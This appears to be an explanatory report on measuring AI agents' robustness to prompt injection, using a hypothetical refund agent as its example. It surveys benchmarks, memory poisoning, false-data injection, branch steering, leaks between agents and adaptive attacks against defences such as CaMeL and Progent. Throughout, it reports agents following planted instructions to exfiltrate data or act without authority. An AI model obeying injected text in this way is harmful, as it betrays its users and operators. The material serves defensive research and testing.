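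Removing the tool for reading stored notes stopped the attack completely on eight of the nine models. Two of those eight were protected partly by luck, because they invented a rule to replace the one they couldn't read, and it happened to be harmless. The agents still completed all their ordinary tasks, but those tasks evidently didn't depend on reading the notes. For the household-goods company's support agent, this defence would remove the main benefit of keeping notes.

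Removing the recall tool brought eight models to an ASR of 0% but raised the ninth, QwQ-32B, from 0% to 100%. With no defence, QwQ-32B wrote a draft addressed to the attacker but then declined to send it. Without the recall tool, it found the original document again, followed its instructions and sent the data in all 40 runs. Leong suggests that the model treated its own note as advice but a company document as an order.

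QwQ-32B's initial resistance was also fragile. The model had completed the attack in all ten runs of an earlier screening. Leong attributes the difference to how much text the model could hold at once, a setting few companies would think of as a security decision. The limit was about 32,000 tokens in the screening and 16,000 in the main test.

Leong chose the nine models because they had been vulnerable in the screening, so 88.6% is not a typical rate for open models. In separate tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never saved the malicious rule in 100 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a warning each time and never carried out the attack.

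Sonnet 4.6 is the same model that gave way in 40% of ClawSafety's cases. The results for these two Claude models vary widely between tests:

| Model | Test | Route of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Wei and colleagues, in OpenClaw | Skill files | 55.0% |
| | | E-mail | 45.0% |
| | | Web pages | 20.0% |
| | Leong | A document saved to memory | 0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Leong | A document saved to memory | 0% |
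| | Wang | Tool outputs and memory | 0% |
| | MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 9.03% |
| | Agent Security Bench | Malicious tools | 20.85% |

Both the attacks and the systems differ, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from each. Wei and colleagues refined their attacks against leading models, while Leong used a single document. But every row is a correct result for the model it names, and a company could truthfully quote a rate of zero for either model.

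### How much an agent remembers

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, provide the clearest case of one model behaving differently in two systems. They ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B in OpenClaw and in HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, with both agents on their default settings. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases and measures whether a malicious instruction gets into long-term memory and whether a saved instruction then affects a later session.

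| Step | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction saved | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Saved instruction affects a later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |

An attack has to pass both steps to do harm. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack, then averaging over the five classes that apply to both agents, gives an attacker about a 5% chance of success against OpenClaw and 44% against HERMES, even though both agents use the same model.

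Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents handle memory. HERMES saves information more readily and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives planted text more chances to get in. It also loads its saved memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it decides to search it. The difference was largest for false statements that look like ordinary facts, such as a made-up company procedure. HERMES saved 64.50% of these and OpenClaw saved 8.33%. The features that let attacks in also help an agent remember what its user told it earlier.

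The two agents differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't change the memory settings one at a time, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They also used only one model. For e-mail, Slack and web pages, they gave the agent the malicious text in a labelled block instead of having it fetch the text with a tool, which may have changed the rates.

Filters designed for prompt injection caught only some of these attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, flagged 67.67% of them and wrongly flagged 1.00% of harmless texts. It caught 84.44% of attacks that contained a recognisable instruction but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary information. PIGuard flagged 38.33%, although it had reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attack to 0% in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate to only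 47.67%. A false statement about company policy contains little for a filter that looks for commands to detect, and it does no harm until the agent relies on it.

Commercial products have also been exposed to attack through long-term memory. Dash and colleagues cite reports of real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure. The Azure report comes from Microsoft's own Defender security researchers. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure an attack's effect within a single session, so a good score on either would not have ruled out this kind of fault.

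## Sharing a recommended design versus being tested

A company that hasn't tested its product against attacks can still cite the product's design as evidence of robustness. The household-goods company might say that its support agent is robust because it reads e-mail in an isolated component, and agents with such a component did well on AgentDojo. This may be a reasonable prediction, but nobody has confirmed it by testing the company's agent.

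A system has *architectural alignment* with a benchmark if it has design features that the benchmark's results support. (This is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) A system has *measured performance* if somebody ran a stated test on a stated version of it and recorded the result. A reviewer can confirm architectural alignment from the design documents alone, but only a test can supply a value for R(s₁, A₀, m₀), the ASR of the company's own agent under the published attacks. The design is at most a reason to expect that value to be low.

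A system can share a recommended design without having been tested, or the reverse. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo against a GPT-5.2 agent with no added defences, a good result for an agent without an isolated component. The support agent has that component but no measured result.

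### How "consistent with" turns into "tested"

Suppose the company writes that its agent's architecture is "consistent with the findings of AgentDojo". A customer may read any of these claims into the sentence:

1. The agent reads e-mail in an isolated component.
2. Agents with such a component had low ASRs on AgentDojo.
3. This agent would probably have a low ASR too.
4. This agent had a low ASR on AgentDojo.

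The company has evidence for the first two statements. The third is an inference from them, and the fourth is false, because no one ran the test on the agent. The company can say that it never claimed the fourth, but a customer comparing the agent with a tested product may treat the two as equivalent.

"Consistent with" is also a weak claim, because a finding is consistent with anything it doesn't rule out. AgentDojo's results don't rule out an agent that has an isolated component and that attackers still hijack 40% of the time.

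The step from the second claim to the third is a real argument, though, and it has four premises:

- **Cause:** the feature itself lowered the ASR in the benchmark.
- **Mechanism:** the feature works in the same way in the new product.
- **Coverage:** attackers have no path around it.
- **Attackers:** the people who attack the product use methods like those in the benchmark.

### Comparing whole systems

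Published comparisons usually rank complete systems, which is weak evidence for the first premise. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, compared their own defence with ten others on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model. Here are some of the results:

| System | Main idea | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a policy | 63.42% | 7.17% |
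| CaMeL | Sends untrusted text to a model that can't use tools | 29.97% | 0.00% |
| IsolateGPT | Runs each application in its own sandbox | 6.25% | 0.00% |
| AgentSys | Has short-lived worker agents read the output of tools | 64.36% | 0.78% |

The last three systems all isolate untrusted material in some way, and all have very low ASRs, but the table can't show how much of each result came from isolation. IsolateGPT completed only one ordinary task in sixteen, and may have resisted attacks mainly because it did so little. CaMeL also applies security policies, and AgentSys has two further defences.

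Comparisons across papers are even weaker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports its own low attack success rates alongside the rates of over 90% that adaptive attacks achieved against other defences. It notes that the set-ups differed and that the figures are "for qualitative contrast, not as a controlled comparison".

In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested eight agent designs that all ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so differences between models can't explain the differences in their results. The agents answered research questions over many turns while the researchers tried 14 classes of attack, such as poisoned documents and attempts to run up the agent's costs. A run counted as a security break if, for example, the agent used a tool without authority or accepted a planted change to its goal. The average break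 rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT.

The model can't explain this gap, but the designs differ in several ways at once, including their tools, retry limits and how they separate planning from memory. The researchers kept such differences when they were intrinsic to a design, and don't claim to rank implementations. A company that builds on LangGraph therefore can't tell which features produced the 0.29, or whether its own settings preserve them. When Puppala and colleagues loosened one setting at a time, the break rate for attacks on delegation between agents rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

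The rates themselves are also uncertain, because the paper's numbers contradict each other. It labels all eight designs as having a break rate of at least 30% for direct prompt injection, but gives an average below 20% for the same attacks and settings.

### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, keep everything else the same and rerun the attacks. The effect of a feature f in system s is then:

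R(s without f, A, m) − R(s, A, m)

In an ablation, the model, attacks and scoring stay fixed, so a difference larger than chance must come from the removed part. Puppala and colleagues ran a few ablations on two of their agents and found that turning off persistent memory reduced breaks from poisoned documents and from manipulated plans by up to 35%. This is evidence about memory in particular, which the ranking of eight designs could not provide.

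AgentSys is a better example, because Wen and colleagues published results for several combinations of its parts. Before the main agent calls a tool, it lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an e-mail address. A worker agent reads the tool's output in a separate context and fills in the fields. The main agent receives only the worker's reply, and the system then discards the worker's context. A validator and a sanitiser support this isolation. If a worker attempts a further tool call that could change something, the validator, another language model, checks the call. If the validator refuses it, the sanitiser deletes text that looks like instructions and the worker tries again.

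| Version | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Isolation only | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| Validator and sanitiser only | 62.49% | 8.62% |
| Isolation and validator | 57.66% | 1.54% |
| Isolation, with the sanitiser applied to all tool output | 50.85% | 0.18% |
| Full system | 64.36% | 0.78% |

Isolation alone removed most of the successful attacks, which is good evidence for the first premise. The size of its effect depends on what other defences are present. Adding isolation to an undefended agent lowered the ASR by 28.47 points, while adding it to an agent with the validator and sanitiser lowered it by 7.84, presumably because those parts already stopped many of the same attacks. For a company that copies only the isolation, the relevant results are the 2.19% ASR and the accompanying loss of about 7 points of benign utility, rather than the full system's 0.78%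 ASR.

When Wen and colleagues removed the validator, they also applied the sanitiser to everything, so the fall from 0.78% to 0.18% doesn't isolate the effect of removing the validator.

Small differences in the table also rest on very few cases. The 0.78% is the unweighted average of the rates in AgentDojo's four settings, which work out to 6 successful attacks in 949 cases. Four of the six were in banking, where the ASR was 2.78%. Banking is probably the closest setting to a support agent that issues refunds.

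Ablations can also show that part of a defence does something different from what its name suggests. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that cleans suspicious material and lets the agent continue. The cleaning step mattered mostly for finishing users' tasks. A version that only blocked the material still allowed no successful attacks, but the agent completed just 55.36% of tasks under attack, less than with no defence.

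### The same layout in three environments

Even a clean experiment measures a feature's effect in one environment. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, varied how agents divide and coordinate their work while keeping the harmful requests and scoring rules fixed. In a star layout, a central agent gives instructions to specialists. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, and in a mesh, the agents communicate without a central coordinator. These are the shares of harmful tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed:

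| Layout | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest layout in the browser but the safest multi-agent layout in the desktop and code environments. The desktop result is weak because the star and the chain differ by only three of 44 harmful tasks. The reversal between browser and code is much larger.

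Hagag and colleagues suggest that the star did badly in the browser because each specialist received a small, harmless-looking instruction, while agents in a mesh could see the whole goal and refuse it. In the coding chain, a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The model also matters, since GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks no matter how the researchers divided the roles.

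These attacks came from malicious users, so the percentages don't apply to prompt injection. But a company that chose the star for its coding agent and cited the code results would be wrong to make the same claim about its browser agent.

### The support agent's isolated reader

The support agent's argument fails at the second premise, which is about mechanism. The agent's e-mail component is a language model without tools. It reads each message and writes a note of a few sentences for a second model, which decides whether to issue a refund. Like AgentSys, the agent has one model that reads untrusted text and another that acts, but the note passed between them can contain anything, including the attacker's own words.

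This can happen even if the attack doesn't hijack the first model. If an e-mail falsely says that a manager has already approved the refund, the first model's note may accurately repeat that statement. The second model then receives the false statement from a source it has reason to trust.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a separate model reads untrusted text, the model that takes actions is protected only if the reader's output is constrained. In one example, an assistant has to find invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most be mistaken for an invoice.

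Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to reach the acting model, but never free text. AgentSys falls between this design and the support agent's:

| Design | What reaches the acting model | What an attacker can still send |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | A free-text note | Any text that the reader repeats |
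| AgentSys | A structured reply with fields requested in advance | Text inside a text field |
| Jacob and colleagues | Numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices | A false value |

AgentSys doesn't fully check the fields it passes. The program that receives a worker's reply checks that it is a valid object in JSON, a standard format for structured data, but not whether the text in a name field is really a name. The validator can't make up for this, because it checks the workers' tool calls but not the main agent's.

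Wen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and tested it with adaptive attacks, which raised the average attack success rate from 0.78% to 2.06% and the banking rate from 2.78% to 6.94%. These tests used the full system, so they don't show how well isolation alone would resist the same attacks. A free-text note also gives attackers much more room than a few named fields, so the support company can't assume even the higher rates apply to its system.

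Free text passed between agents is a known route for attacks. In Wang's two-agent experiment, the model that wrote the summary affected whether planted text reached the second agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate for injections through messages between agents. The support agent might do better or worse, depending partly on which model writes its notes.

The company could bring its mechanism closer to the tested ones by replacing the note with an order number, a reason from a fixed list and a yes or no for whether the customer attached a photograph. The refund model would look up the price itself. This would keep instructions in an e-mail from reaching the refund model, but a customer could still lie about a broken lamp.

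Restricting the data types might also make an agent somewhat less useful. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, it reduced the attack success rate to 0% for a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent. The first two kept their benign utility, but the bug-fixing agent's fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, probably because descriptions in ordinary language help with fixing bugs. Complaints about household goods may also be hard to reduce to a list.

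### Paths around the feature

Even if the company makes this change, the third premise could still fail, because the refund model also reads order records, which include delivery instructions that customers typed. That text never passes through the isolated reader. Notes saved in earlier sessions could also carry old attacks directly to the refund model.

*L3M* (2026) describes a very narrow channel, in which an isolated agent reads a bug report and returns one of three words to the agent that acts. Each call lets the report influence the acting agent by at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, provided its timing and failures reveal nothing else. But the paper warns that the pattern "helps only if it is used", because if the acting agent also opens the report, it will read any instruction in it.

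Two protective features can interfere with each other. Meta-SecAlign, the defence that trains a model to ignore injected instructions, relies on the trained model reading the untrusted text. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) examines agents that delegate this reading to a second model, which returns its internal working state instead of text. The trained model then answers without reading the source. A company could truthfully list both the trained model and the separate reader as recommended features, even though adding the reader removes the condition the training relies on.

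To support this premise, a team must map every route by which outside text can reach the acting model. A diagram of the intended route is not enough, because developers often add tools and data sources later.

### Attackers who supply false data

The fourth premise fails if the product's attackers do something that the feature wasn't built to stop. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* compares injected instructions with injected data, where the attacker gets an agent to rely on false information. In tests on agents that all used GPT-5.2, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against any of the defences. False data succeeded 22.2% to 50.0% of the time against every defence except a strict version of CaMeL, which stopped it completely.

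The version of CaMeL without security policies is the most relevant to the support agent. It stores untrusted data where the planning model can't read it, and it reduced the success rate of false-data attacks from 49.1% to 25.0%. The remaining attacks worked partly because the isolated model extracted the wrong values. Isolation helped far less here than its results against injected instructions might suggest, which matters for a refund desk because many of its attackers will only want the agent to accept false information.

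Wen and colleagues' isolation lowered the ASR by more than 28 points on the much older GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-5.2, the same attacks would rarely succeed even without isolation, since the undefended agent's ASR against instructions was only 0.2%. Isolation would therefore have almost nothing to prevent, as happened with PromptGuard on GPT-5 Mini.

In a well-known medical case, a plausible mechanism led doctors to the wrong treatment. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to drug treatment. In 1991 Echt and colleagues reported that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The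 drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but raised mortality. Similarly, a company can confirm that its e-mail reader is isolated and still lose more money to fraud, for instance if confidence in the design leads it to stop requiring employee approval for refunds.

### When a design argument is useful

A team that hasn't built its agent yet has nothing to test, but it still has to choose a design. Wen and colleagues' ablation is a sound reason to consider isolation with structured replies. Jacob and colleagues' results give further support because they come from different tasks and a stricter version of the same idea. If the alternative is one model that reads every e-mail and can issue any refund, the team can prefer the isolated design without knowing what its ASR will be.

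The argument also makes testable predictions. If the mechanism carries over, a harmless marker phrase in an incoming e-mail should never appear in the refund model's input, and switching off the isolation should raise the ASR. The first prediction is easy to check because it doesn't require writing an attack. If the phrase does appear, either the reader is passing text along or there is a path around it.

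Sometimes a design argument is the only evidence available before launch. A new product has no record of real attacks, and a newly discovered kind of attack may not have a test suite yet. The company can limit how much depends on the argument, for example by starting with small refunds that an employee has to approve. It should record which premises it has checked, so that later readers don't mistake the argument for a test result.

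The argument is strongest when it doesn't depend on how closely real attacks resemble those in a test suite. For example, no attacker can send an instruction through a yes-or-no field if the software enforces the restriction and lets no other text through.

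## Security guarantees that come from the design

A design guarantee is a security property that follows from a system's design as long as certain assumptions hold. A yes-or-no field that software enforces is a small example. Several research groups have tried to get such guarantees for whole agents. They accept that an attacker may fool the model, so they put ordinary software between the model and its tools to decide which actions go ahead.

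### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on the software developer Simon Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks her agent to find the notes of Monday's meeting and e-mail a summary to her colleague Priya:

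1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python program. The program fetches the notes, has a second model summarise them and sends the summary to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, and the planning model never reads them.
3. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
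4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the record of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their records against a policy. If the policy bars sending private data to people without access to it, and Priya has no access to the notes, the interpreter blocks the e-mail.

Suppose an attacker has hidden in the notes an instruction to forward them to a stranger. The second model may follow it and write a useless summary, but it can't send anything, and the program contains no step that e-mails a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a new branch.

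Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values the plan uses. If the user hadn't given Priya's address, the program might have used the second model to find it in the notes. An attacker who had put a false address there would receive the summary, even though the agent followed its plan exactly. Only the policy check in step 5 could prevent this.

### Labels and permission rules

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model choose one action at a time. It attaches two labels to all data, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. Data that combines two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. When a tool returns data less trusted than what the planning model has read so far, FIDES hides it in a variable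 and shows the model only the variable's name.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and add a check between it and its tools. A rule might allow Slack messages to Alice and nobody else, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

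A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks this condition. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval.

| Defence | What the planning model reads | What the software checks | What the design is meant to guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The request and tool descriptions | Where each argument came from and who may read it | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and data goes only where the policy allows |
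| FIDES | The request and sufficiently trusted tool results, with the rest hidden unless the model asks for it | The labels on the action and its arguments | Actions that require trusted data can't rely on untrusted data |
| Progent | Everything, including untrusted text | The tool's name and arguments | The agent's permissions can't grow without approval |

### What the guarantees depend on

In the earlier notation, let m count only actions that the policy forbids. A design guarantee then means that R(s, A, m) = 0 for every set of attacks A, including attacks that nobody has written yet. A company that relies on one needs four things to be true of its own product:

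- Every action passes through the check.
- The policy forbids the actions that would do harm.
- The labels are correct, if the defence uses labels.
- The enforcing code has no gaps.

The first condition can fail because of how a company installs the defence. Progent has a proxy version that a company can add without changing the agent's code, but Shi and colleagues warn that it can't control built-in tools that bypass the proxy.

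The policy is a common weak point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantee depends heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when they write policies by hand. If the household-goods company's policy allowed refunds of up to $200, a fraudulent refund of $150 wouldn't violate it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without a policy, so their agents had control-flow integrity but no protection against a false address. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo with suitable policies, but that practical attacks got through when they switched the policy checks off. A customer therefore can't tell from a defence's name which guarantee a product has.

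The labels that mark text as trusted or untrusted can be wrong from the start. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems generally trust the user's own input, which is a mistake if somebody has tricked the user into pasting in hostile text. For the household-goods company, the user may be the attacker. If the company gives a customer's e-mail to CaMeL's planning model as the request, an attacker who wrote that e-mail can control the plan. The company would have to use its own standing instructions as the trusted request and treat every e-mail as untrusted data.

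### Secure agents in an insecure system

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the applicants, but the database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address.

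The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request, including the attacker's instruction, as trusted and added a step that e-mailed the data out.

The researchers also proved that this problem is general. Under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system in which agents call each other in this way lacks control-flow integrity if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their solution is to send instructions and data separately and to keep each value's record as it moves between agents. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each suite's tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases per model:

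| Model | ASR without CaMeL | ASR with CaMeL in each agent | ASR with the solution added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The results in the middle column look almost perfect, but those systems didn't have the guarantee. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, but an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. For a claim about what attackers can never do, the proof and the single working attack are better evidence than the low average.

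### Gaps in the enforcing code

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two kinds of gap in CaMeL's tracking. A value can depend on a secret without being labeled secret, because the interpreter misses some indirect dependencies. CaMeL also retries failed programs using code outside the tracked part of the system, so whether an attempt fails can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

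CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work, according to Garby and colleagues. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make it hard to establish strong guarantees about information flow. FIDES has a proof, but only of a limited property called explicit secrecy, which covers secrets that the agent passes on directly but not what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because a stricter rule would block too many useful actions.

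Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter and used a computer to check the proofs of its security. Attacks on an agent that used it still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A proof covers only the property it states, and a benchmark may count an attack as successful even if it doesn't violate that property.

### Harms that break no rule

Some attacks succeed without the agent taking any forbidden action. Suppose a planted review leads a shopping agent to report that a faulty heater is safe. The agent has only written a summary, but the user may buy the heater because of it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks of this kind, and Shi and colleagues do the same for Progent. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product to other valid options.

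An attacker can also influence which branch of an approved plan an agent follows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) treats this as a failure of data-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data not determine the branch or any security-critical details of an action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such attacks on agents that operate a web browser in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. For example, if a plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears, an attacker can get the agent to click on an advertisement by disguising it as a cookie notice. Writing a policy for this case is hard because a click, unlike a call to an e-mail tool, has no fixed meaning.

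In other tasks, what the agent should do depends on untrusted text. A user may want her agent to read an e-mail and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to her calendar. CaMeL handles this by asking the user to approve the action, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and that attackers can target users' judgement. Whether a customer deserves a refund also depends partly on what the customer says.

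### Measured results that come with a guarantee

Papers on these defences usually report benchmark scores alongside the guarantee, but the scores don't carry over to other systems as the guarantee does. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Utility, the share of tasks solved, depends on the model, the tasks and the policies. Wen and colleagues measured about 30% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and no attacks. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on the banking tasks. Without the checks, CaMeL lacks part of the guarantee, so a company shouldn't expect the utility of one version with the security of the other.

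Stronger models seem to lose less performance when CaMeL is added. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Attack success rates (ASRs) need the same caution. In Shi and colleagues' main test, which used GPT-4o, Progent lowered the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Progent guarantees that permissions can't grow without approval, but this test simulated a careless user who approved every request for more permissions. The 1.0% therefore depends heavily on how well a language model wrote the policies. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the ASR fell to 0%.

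### Progent under an adaptive attack

Adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Narisetty and colleagues examined whether enforcement outside the model does better by testing Progent. They used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites with every injection task in the same suite, and ran the study three times.

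Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. The aim was to get the policy-writing model to allow it. These are the average attack success rates:

| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
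| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one overall. These results agree with those of Shi and colleagues, who had reported ASRs of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% under their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o.

In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded about twice as often as the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the difference as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 points it is larger than the standard deviation of either rate (0.7 and 1.3 points). Still, the rates match only 4 successes in 216 attempts for the standard attack and 8 for the adaptive one, which are too few to show whether the adaptive attack had an advantage there.

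The workspace suite can't show whether Progent stops attacks, because the attacks failed even without it. In the example the researchers traced, the agent read the planted instruction but only answered the user's question.

Narisetty and colleagues draw cautious conclusions. They tested one defence on one weak model with one hand-written attack, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed. The attack presented the harmful action as routine, which may have made the agent itself less likely to carry it out, so the low ASR could partly reflect a weak attack. They didn't try attacks that used the model's internal calculations, or attacks that stayed within the tools Progent already allowed. The second omission is especially important because Progent's guarantee doesn't cover those attacks. They also work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

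With Progent, the agent in this test completed only 27.1% of user tasks under the standard attack, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task.

### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

A plan made before the agent has read anything works only if the request determines the steps. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo hides this limitation, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in their benchmark do. Each task also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request on a checkout page for the user to log in first. A defence that ignores every outside instruction will therefore fail the task.

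The benchmark covers shopping, work on GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Besides CaMeL and Progent, Li and colleagues tested DRIFT, which draws up constraints in advance but can revise them during the task. These are some of the results:

| Defence | GPT-4o: benign utility | GPT-4o: ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro: benign utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 37.80% | 51.67% | 20.61% |
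| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Progent | 6.67% | 1.69% | 25.00% | 1.59% |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 0.83% | 36.67% | 1.09% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its attack success rate of zero is uninformative. An AgentDyn task offers about 33 tools on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and Progent's policy-writing model often failed to predict which ones the agent would need. These errors built up over long tasks until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. DRIFT lost less utility, but it also relied on its initial plan.

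Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is small and that its attacks are weak against the newest models, so its attack success rates are less informative than its utility results. They told the agents to complete tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping. In a real product, a person could approve an unexpected step, which would allow some of the failed tasks to succeed. Three of the researchers helped develop DRIFT, which performed best of these three defences on their benchmark.

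CaMeL scored zero on a benchmark that consists entirely of tasks it handles badly. A company whose agent mostly follows a fixed routine could expect CaMeL to fail on a much smaller share of tasks. The support agent may qualify if it always reads the message, looks up the order and applies the refund rules. Before adopting CaMeL, the company could check a sample of past requests and count how many the agent could have planned for without reading the customer's message.

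Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by having the planning model write branches in advance for whatever might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models had without the defence. But the extra branches give an attacker more approved paths to steer the agent into.

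## How to test the deployed system itself

The household-goods company believes that the isolated reader, which passes notes on e-mails to the refund model, protects its support agent from prompt injection. So far it has only a design argument for this. To find out whether the reader protects the agent, a team has to attack the agent with and without it.

Official guidance helps with parts of this testing. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, describes a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own goals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives detailed advice on running automated tests. It excludes agent evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to break a system), but notes that many of its practices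 also apply to agents. A team can borrow attack methods from CAISI's tests of agent hijacking.

### The claim and the attacker

The team starts by writing a claim that a test could refute. "The agent is robust" is too vague. A better claim, using an invented version number, is that text from a customer doesn't cause version 12 of the support agent to request a refund that the company's rules forbid.

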